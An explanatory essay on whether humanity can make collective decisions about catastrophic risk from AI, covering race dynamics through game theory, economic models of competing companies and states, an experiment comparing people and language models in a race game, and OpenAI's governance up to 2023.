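# Can humanity decide its future together? Markets, states and collective decisions about catastrophic risk

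## The argument and the conditions for a collective decision

A group makes a collective decision when it chooses through a procedure that is open to the people affected and binds anyone who could defeat the choice. Town councils and parliaments do this regularly. Governments and scientists have faced the question of whether humanity as a whole can do the same with the atomic bomb, the ozone layer, the climate and genetic engineering, and they now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). The question is most urgent for catastrophic risks, because one company's or country's mistake could harm everyone. These are risks of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

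Today's debate is mostly about AI. A handful of frontier AI companies, the ones that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, compete with one another, and some of them aim at superintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Critics who agree on little else share one complaint about this race, which is that nobody decides how fast it goes. Written out as premises, the complaint runs:

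1. Companies that compete for customers and capital set the pace of development.
2. Rivals overtake any company that holds back alone.
3. States stand in the same relation to each other: a state that slows its own companies loses ground to states that do not.
4. No body has the power to bind all of these companies and states.
5. So the pace of development, and the amount of risk that everyone bears, is an outcome that no one has chosen.

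The premises are claims of fact, and some are less certain than they look. One of these is the claim that rivals overtake the cautious. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assume that the first company to build a given kind of system gains at least a moderate advantage. They concede that this may be wrong, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules. They also consider drug makers, which profit from reaching the market early too, yet have not raced to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

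Inside one country, then, a legislature can bind every competitor at once, so the argument fails unless rivalry between states stops legislatures from doing so. Milner and Solstad offer some evidence of that rivalry in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that stiffer competition among states makes governments more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because leaders fear attack or coercion by better-equipped neighbors. But they mostly study technology that states adopt from abroad, so their evidence bears only indirectly on a race to invent something dangerous.

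### Four versions of the complaint

The oldest version of the argument is Marxist. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx contrasted the order inside a workshop, where the owner assigns every task, with the "anarchy" of production in society at large, where nobody decides how much of each good to make. He added that an individual capitalist's good or ill will hardly matters, because competition acts on every capitalist as an outside force. Friedrich Engels made the contrast between workshop and society a slogan in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880). In the 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism*, the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick applies this tradition to AI. The essay opens with the Grand Canyon, which a river carved without any plan or coordination. Butterick cites Marx's remark that workers had to learn to distinguish machinery from its use by capital, and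 treats AI as an accelerator of centuries-old trends.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) thinks that competition for profit is only part of the trouble, so replacing the market may not cure it. He uses Moloch, the god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, to stand for whatever keeps a system going when its own members hate it. Alexander grants that capitalism is a big part of this, but he also imagines a country with no market and two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill any person who breaks a rule, criticizes it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen would like to stop, but none dares to go first, so the shocks continue. Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps, and says that imagining the system as an agent brings out "the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

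Alexander collects examples, while the political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, offers a theory of history. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe argued that military and economic competition selects among societies roughly as natural selection does among organisms. Dafoe explained the mechanism in a February 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. When a new technology appears, many groups are free to ignore it until one group adopts it and gains an edge. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group. In Dafoe's phrase, technology "merely opens the door", and competition pushes people through. Dafoe holds that the theory fits some scales better than others, so a firm or a town may be able to shape the technology it uses even if the long-run course of history can't be changed. Some critics answer that such claims take agency away from citizens.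 Dafoe replies that citizens who misjudge what they can change will waste their effort.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a different charge that sounds similar. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres accuses the companies of acting "without our permission or consent" and calls this tyranny. Torres recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2016 that the company planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, but this never happened. Torres also uses the executives' own forecasts against them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of disaster at 25 percent, and Elon Musk has put it at 20 percent. Torres writes that if a fertilizer company in Toronto announced a compound that might detonate and kill everyone in North America, the authorities would rush to arrest its managers.

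On this account, a few executives do decide, and the problem is that they have no mandate. That conflicts with the conclusion that no one has chosen the outcome. Both can be true only because an executive chooses whether a company takes part in the race, while no executive chooses how fast the whole field moves. How much blame a participant deserves depends on whether leaving would change anything.

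Torres has weaker support for the claim that a public vote would probably end the whole enterprise. The evidence comes from two surveys. In a Glassdoor survey, favorable views of AI among US employees fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent. In a 2026 Pew study, half of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent felt more excited than concerned. People who are concerned about AI would not necessarily vote to shut down research, and both surveys cover only the United States.

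### Externalities and public goods

An outcome that nobody chose can still be good. No one sets the price of bread in a large city, and few people mind. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which every company would be better off if all of them stopped, but customers gain because they don't. The complaint about AI therefore also depends on externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in the decision that caused them. When a car's brakes fail, for example, it may hit a pedestrian who, unlike the driver, had no part in buying it. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm, and Askell and colleagues expect AI to produce a lot of it, some of it affecting future generations, who can neither sue nor take their business elsewhere.

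Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms sharing a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm installs one, each makes $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off and makes $999, while the others make $699. Other owners notice and do the same. Once four hundred filters are off, Steve makes $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the owners who still filter make $300.

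One farm's waste does $1,000 of damage a month, and $999 of that is an externality, because it falls on other people. The $300 filter is worth buying for the lake as a whole, but not for the owner, who would avoid only $1 of damage.

Clean water in this lake is a public good because no farm can shut another out from it, and one farm's benefit leaves no less for the others. People undersupply public goods because they can enjoy them without paying, and how badly they undersupply them depends on how selfish they are. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander tacitly assumes complete selfishness, and that 95 percent selfishness would change the result. It would not change the result for the lake, at least on the most literal reading. An owner who counted each dollar a neighbor loses as five cents of his own would put the cost of his waste at about $51,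 still far below $300. To reach $300, he would have to count each dollar as about 30 cents. The objection is stronger for harms that reach billions of people, because even slight concern for each of them adds up to a great deal.

But concern for others helps only if holding back does some good, and with a dangerous technology it may do none. In the lake every filter removes some waste. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a case in which the least careful developer sets the risk for all. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, and past some unknown threshold they kill everybody. A player's expected payoff is

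(1 − F) × s × π − F

where F is the chance of catastrophe, s is the player's chance of winning, and π is what winning is worth to that player when the loss from a catastrophe counts as 1. F depends only on the loosest restraints that anyone has chosen. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one therefore lowers its own s and leaves F exactly where it was. So every player loosens until all are at the same level, and whether a given level can last depends solely on the player who values victory most.

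In this model, a complete lack of restraint is always stable. Restraint can be stable too, as long as a small technical lead does not decide who wins. Once a lead becomes decisive enough, only recklessness is stable, even if every player cares far more about survival than about victory. Polborn also finds that recklessness tends to be worst with exactly two rivals, because a small lead is less likely to decide a contest among more players. Unfortunately, two is also the easiest number of parties to bring into negotiations.

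### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Polborn's two kinds of outcome correspond to two standard games. In both tables below, two companies choose between working carefully and working fast. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for what each company prefers.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
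|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. A does better by going fast in either case, and the same holds for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, though they would each get 3 if both were careful.

The assurance game, also called the stag hunt:

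| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the reward for racing ahead of a careful rival has changed, from 5 to 2. Now A prefers to be careful if B is careful, and to be fast if B is fast. Both companies want the outcome where both are careful, and each hesitates only because it doubts that the other will be.

Askell and colleagues give a rule for when cooperation is rational. Applied to these payoffs, it shows that trust can make care rational in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from going fast, so care is the better choice whenever p is above one half. A phone call, a good reputation or an open laboratory could be enough to raise p above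 that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from going fast is 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which exceeds 3p for every value of p, so A would go fast even if certain that B would be careful.

Escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. Suppose an authority fines any company that goes fast by 3 points. Racing ahead of a careful rival then yields 2, and racing alongside a fast one yields −2, so care is the better choice whatever the other company does. A common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competitor at the same time, works this way. Repeated dealings can also help, because they let companies punish each other for cheating. Askell and colleagues note that this can bring a prisoner's dilemma close to an assurance game, but that very rapid AI progress would remove this benefit because the contest might be over after one round.

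Which of the two games AI companies are playing depends on what they believe. An executive who thinks the winner will dominate the world economy expects the payoff of 5. One who thinks a carelessly built superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, expects the 2 or something lower. If these two executives run rival companies, the cautious one cannot rely on trust, because the other prefers to race. Economists have built calibrated models to quantify such races. The tables are simplified, because caution comes in degrees and a company can be reckless without meaning to be.

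### Five conditions

The fish farmers try to save themselves. Steve proposes a pact, and everyone signs except Mike, who keeps polluting and earns $999 a month until the others abandon the pact. The pact lacked at least one of the five things a group needs to make a decision that holds: shared information, a forum for those affected, a decision rule, power to bind, and verification.

Without shared information, people cannot tell what they are choosing. During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but hardly anyone outside the project knew about the question. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million, and it was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, since the real uncertainty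 was whether the physicists had the right model at all, and an early hydrogen bomb later produced two and a half times its calculated yield.

A forum matters because the people who make or buy a technology may not be the people it harms. Courts, for example, buy software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. Askell and colleagues point out that if the software is biased, it harms defendants, who are not its customers.

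A decision rule determines what happens when people disagree. In the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session and void everything it had passed, and foreign powers learned to bribe deputies. Majority rule makes it easier to act, but it overrides people who may have good reasons to object.

Mike is an example of why a collective decision needs the power to bind. Voluntary schemes in real industries also run into people like him. The American chemical industry regulates itself through a program called Responsible Care, and the nuclear power industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because a government regulator stands behind it and can impose real penalties.

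Even people who intend to keep an agreement need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping it too. If an owner cannot see whether his neighbors' filters are running, he may conclude from a month of dirty water that they are cheating and switch off his own. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors".

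Small groups often meet these conditions without noticing. Six friends choosing a restaurant can see one another and know the options. On a global scale, each condition takes deliberate work, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. Inspectors need access to the things that companies and armies keep secret, and a forum open to billions will not reach a decision quickly.

### Whether humanity can decide anything

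The demand for a forum rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. Torres appeals to it in asking why people everywhere have no say. The principle is persuasive as a protest but much harder to apply. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what the group decides, so nobody can draw up the list of voters beforehand. His solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means nearly everyone alive. Including so many people seems absurd for most policies but about right for a technology that could kill everyone, although it still leaves out the unborn.

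A more basic doubt is whether "humanity" can decide at all, since it has no beliefs or intentions and has never met as a group. Someone who says that humanity should slow down may only mean that other people should do what the speaker wants. Torres's essay is open to this suspicion because it repeatedly makes claims about what "we" want without any procedure that could establish them.

Voting does not remove the doubt, because a group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Suppose three countries vote on whether superintelligence is dangerous and whether anything so dangerous must be stopped. Country A accepts both propositions, country B accepts only the first, and country C accepts only the second. Each proposition passes by two votes to one. Yet only country A wants to stop superintelligence, so a direct vote on stopping it fails by two to one. The group has accepted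 both propositions and rejected what follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit build on cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011). They conclude that a group can still be an agent, provided that its procedures keep its judgments consistent and its members act on the results. Courts, companies and states manage this to varying degrees.

By that standard humanity is not an agent now. Neither were the thousand fish farmers, but being separate people does not prevent them from setting up a council with inspectors and fines. A collective decision requires a procedure that people can use and that binds them, not a single mind. States that disagree about nearly everything can join the same treaty. The doubt is still a valid warning about scale, because larger groups need procedures with more power, and that power can do more harm. *Notes From Moloch* quotes Alexander describing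 this as a tradeoff "between discoordination and tyranny".

The main rival answers to the complaint make that tradeoff differently. Supporters of regulated markets would keep competing companies and have governments make them pay for the harm they cause. Advocates of democratic planning would set investment and production through public deliberation instead of profit or central command. Others want a world authority with power over all states in at least one field, such as atomic energy. Supporters of polycentric governance would rely on many overlapping centers of decision, from cities to treaties, with no single one in charge. A final group denies that any collective choice is needed, because it believes free exchange and scattered experiments handle new technology better than a common decision could.

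## Why competing AI companies move faster than they would together

The tables above used invented payoffs, so they can show why two companies might both hurry, but not how much difference hurrying makes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates that difference in a model of three companies, comparing what happens when they race with what happens under a common rule. In the main scenario, the racing companies get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6 percent. These figures come from one scenario and are not a forecast.

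### From compute to the chance of catastrophe

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

Each company has a supply of compute (chips, data centers and the electricity to run them) that doubles every six months whatever the company does. The company chooses how to divide it among customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent.

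Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at which capability grows. Better models also help with the research, so by the end of the period the same compute produces ten times as much progress as at the start. A company at full speed therefore needs about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish.

Together these assumptions give the length of the takeoff period in months for any research share x:

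T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x))

A company that gives research 50 percent of its compute finishes the work in 18 months. Halving the share adds only about four months, because compute keeps growing in the meantime. Under the common rule, research gets 0.06 percent of compute, which nearly halts it. The work still finishes in 69 months because by then total compute has grown nearly three-thousandfold.

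Safety research meanwhile builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger. The hazard λ is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, v is the speed at which capability grows, and k is the danger of each step up to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later stage by 0.36. A slower company therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level, so the danger h lasts longer.

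Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a P of about 11 percent. P is a little lower than H because a catastrophe can happen only once. At full speed H is about 1.39, so P is 75 percent. Three quarters of that H comes from the last three months.

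### The prize and the shared risk

In this model, two forces push a company to move faster. One is a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half of the whole industry's final value. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning it. A company a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. The prize gives the industry as a whole no reason to hurry, because one of the companies will win it however fast they move.

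The other force is an externality. When one company speeds up, it raises the chance that all three lose everything, but it considers only its own loss, which is a third of the harm to the industry. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar problem when a company deploys AI agents that nobody has checked. The company keeps the gains, but others share the risk.

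To see how the forces combine, consider one extra month of delay. Under a common rule the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later, at 0.25 percent a month. The rule therefore accepts the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing company loses the same 0.25 percent, plus 2.5 percent from worse odds of winning the prize, which makes 2.75 percent. Since it feels only a third of the danger, the month has to remove three times as much, about 0.083, before the company will wait. That is 33 times what the common rule requires. In general, for N companies, the hurdle is

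N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead matters, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
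| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by a year at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Neither the prize nor the externality alone produces anything close to the 50 percent research share, so it is hard to say how much of the danger is due to the prize. Removing the prize's reward for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average drops to 44 percent and the externality matters more.

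Requiring more safety research is less effective if companies can still choose their speed. If a rule makes all three use 25 percent of their compute for safety, they put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. A weakness of the model is that it ignores the companies' income before the end of the takeoff period, so they can afford to use all their compute for safety and capability research and leave none for customers.

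### One company's restraint, extra rivals and shared findings

Suppose one of the three companies adopts the 0.06 percent share alone. Its rivals slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The cautious company has removed its own third of the hazard, but the other two are still racing each other. If they had not slowed at all, the risk would have been about 61 percent, so their slowing accounts for only about four percentage points of the drop.

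Adding companies makes the problem worse because each company has one more rival to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the harm it causes. This assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same as companies join. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, companies may spend less on research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case as the number of companies goes from one to five.

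Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and the more firms there are, the more of the pool goes to speed and the less to safety. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. On this view, mergers could make the race safer. Polborn's 2025 model gives the opposite result, because extra competitors make a small lead less decisive. Gan assumes instead that a month's lead is worth the same against each rival, however many there are.

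Complete openness would also slow every company to the pace of the common rule. If they all published their capability findings immediately, they would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a company win the prize. The externality would vanish too. A company working alone gets the full benefit of its extra speed but bears only a third of the danger. On a shared frontier, the same extra effort would bring everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, so the company's benefit would shrink to match its share of the danger.

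In practice, a company could publish late or keep its best work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever it published. The model also covers only catastrophes in which developers lose control. It leaves out people misusing published methods, which is a common reason for opposing openness.

### Where the numbers come from and when they fail

Several of the headline figures are forecasters' judgments that Gan uses as inputs to the model. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In the same example, the forecasters estimate that government caps on each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent, and Gan uses this figure to set how fast safety research works in the model.

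The 50 percent research share is also an assumption. Gan chooses the value of κ that makes this share each company's best choice. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be if companies race at this speed, and what a common rule would then change. It can't show that competition causes them to race at this speed.

No such value of κ exists when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Packing the same 75 percent risk into less time makes each month more dangerous, so moving faster reduces exposure by shortening the time spent at risk. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals spend half their compute on research would do better either to stop almost completely or to go at full speed. The 13-month limit is worrying because the same forecasters' median estimates for the takeoff period, as Gan reports them, range from 9 to 18 months.

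The calibration also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, and surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan answers that a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than the average future these surveys ask about. That seems reasonable, but it means the results depend on a fairly pessimistic assumption.

Neither failure eliminates the race. With κ at its usual value, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into research. When risk is low, impatience and the externality push them past 50 percent even without a prize.

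The common rule is also an odd benchmark, because it maximizes only the companies' joint value at the end of the takeoff period. It ignores the deaths of everyone else and the harm of waiting over four years longer for medical advances. Counting the deaths would favor going slower and counting the delay would favor going faster, so 69 months is not an estimate of the right speed for society. The model also makes each company choose one fixed research share, which rules out the simplest kind of cooperation, in which each company holds back as long as the others do.

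### When two firms can pause without a government

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. The safety line advances at a fixed speed g, which is below a racing firm's speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm's capability is above the safety line, and it does not become less likely as the leader gets further ahead. A firm's profit grows at the rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

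What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race forever from the safety line:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting joint restraint is an equilibrium when they start level on the safety line.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, here by keeping to the safety line.
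- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable, but racing whatever happens is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Two firms that are level each earn 0.40 times their starting profit if both keep to the safety line, and about 0.34 if both race. But if a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm should race too. With a small lead, it earns 0.345 by racing at once, and 0.340 if it waits for the rival to catch up before racing. This is a continuing assurance game, in which each firm's decision to race depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back.

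Two firms can sustain restraint if each holds back as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other breaks away. This is easier when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater and the firms are more patient. The firms care only about their own profits, so concern for the public would help further. But they need to start early. A leader already far above the safety line keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to danger for too long.

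The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies have their newest models in-house before anyone outside sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks away gains a permanent lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival notices. At low danger the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is, at high danger they can sustain it however long the lag is, and in between they can sustain it only if the lag is short. With a constant hazard of 0.7 and the same profit figures, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.2 units of time, in which a racing firm could raise its own profit by about half if its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment.

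Profit-seeking firms can therefore hold back without a government under some conditions, but it is doubtful that AI companies meet them. Both firms in the model know exactly where the safety line is and how fast it moves. Nobody can identify such a line for real AI systems, so if one company set it higher than its rival did, the rival would think it was cheating even though it believed it was keeping the bargain.

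### Two views of rivalry between countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, comes to a much bleaker conclusion about such a race. Two countries can each deploy AGI first. Doing so costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V; otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

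Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The loss appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the cost is 1, the prize 10, the chance of safety 80 percent and the loss 100. The leader expects −13 and the follower −20, so each country wants to go first, even though the expected payoff from deploying is negative. If the loss is 1,000, the payoffs are −193 and −200, and the leader is still ahead by 7. Tan calls the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 1.25 to about 26 when the loss is 100, and raising the loss to 1,000 extends it to about 251 without deterring either country.

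A country's confidence in its own caution makes the race worse. If it believes the chance of catastrophe would be five percentage points lower with its own system than with its rival's, going first is worth an extra 5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and an extra 50 when the loss is 1,000. Because this incentive grows with the loss, the people who are most afraid of a catastrophe may race the hardest.

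Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a deposit that the leader forfeits for deploying an uncertified system. This would break the symmetry because only the leader pays it, but closing the region completely would require a deposit of twice the loss D, which no country or company could post. The second is to share the prize, and in the example above the loser would need to receive about 49 percent of it. By the same logic, a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to adopt measures like these.

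Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that self-interest can favor a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C if there is a catastrophe.

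Their formulas give thresholds for C when two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the entire prize, and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it could count on the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard gambles on catching up. A smaller prize for winning lowers all the thresholds. More uncertainty also lowers them when the states are evenly matched.

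The two papers reach opposite results because they differ on whether a country's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, and the danger is the same either way. For Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was. If two evenly matched states race, the risk is 15 percent. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning, which lowers the risk to about 12 percent. When C is large enough, that small reduction outweighs the prize. If the pausing state had no chance of winning, the reduction would be zero and C would cancel, as in Tan's paper. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. A state that holds back from a first strike survives, so in that case a greater catastrophe does deter it.

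The 18 percent figure is hard to believe for a real moratorium, since a state that has stopped work can hardly finish first. That weakens the claim that a state would pause alone. The case for pausing together is stronger, because a state that defects from a joint pause raises the risk from zero to about 12 percent and bears some of that risk itself.

The bleak assumption fits the last weeks of a race, when a rival is about to deploy whatever anyone else decides, but it fits much less well years earlier, when waiting gives safety research time to work. Tan partly accepts this. If monitoring shows that the rival is still far from ready, the leader can put safety first. But monitoring could also show a trailing company that it is about to lose and provoke it into deploying too soon, so transparency, which helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can also do harm in Tan's.

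Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of open letters, opinion polls, summit declarations and the founding of AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024. All of this is compatible with governments thinking that losing the race would be worse. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

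### People and language models in a simplified race

The models of companies and countries all assume that players work out their best move, but real players may not. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a simplified development race and compared seven of them with 340 people from an earlier experiment. In each round, two players choose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also pays more. The race ends at an unpredictable point after at least five rounds. The player who is ahead wins a large prize but may then lose everything, and the risk grows with the share of unsafe moves. Only the winner faces this risk, so the game has no shared catastrophe.

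People made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The language models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, but the averages don't show how differently the players behaved. Most of the games fit one of eleven patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

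It is also unclear how well language models follow such a game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not run this full test on the seven models, so the result may not apply to them.

The results from human players fit the theory less well. The experimenters set the winner's maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent. An evolutionary model of the game predicts that players will choose the unsafe move 98 percent of the time when the maximum is 60 percent, but only 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. The original experiment found no clear difference in how people played at those two levels.

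## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies designed to resist market pressure

Most economic models of the AI race assume that a company maximizes its owners' returns. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to build companies that would also pursue other goals. At both companies, a body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors. How well this works depends on who can overrule that body, and on people with no formal power over it, such as staff who can resign and investors who can withhold money.

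### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in late 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in seed funding, according to Vice's *OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity now includes seeking profit*. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could demand a return or vote out the board.

OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company's main duty was to humanity. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI was promising to leave the race at its most dangerous stage, but it alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, which turned out to be expensive.

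To raise money, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any excess would go to the nonprofit, which OpenAI said would keep control. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* justifies the cap by arguing that without it, the company would have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and might deploy something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap that high affects only extreme successes, and below it investors gain from growth as they would at any other company. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

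The nonprofit's board had the formal power to dismiss anyone at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, it fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The board's legal powers had not changed, but more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. The board could have refused to reinstate him, but OpenAI might then have lost nearly all its employees.

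Even the directors' duties were disputed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told director Helen Toner that she had violated her duties by voting for the firing. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that her duty was to humanity, not shareholders.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, caused the crisis. The crisis shows that staff and investors could defeat the board, but not that they would have done so if the board had been trying to stop a dangerous model.

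### What OpenAI's investors and regulators got in 2025

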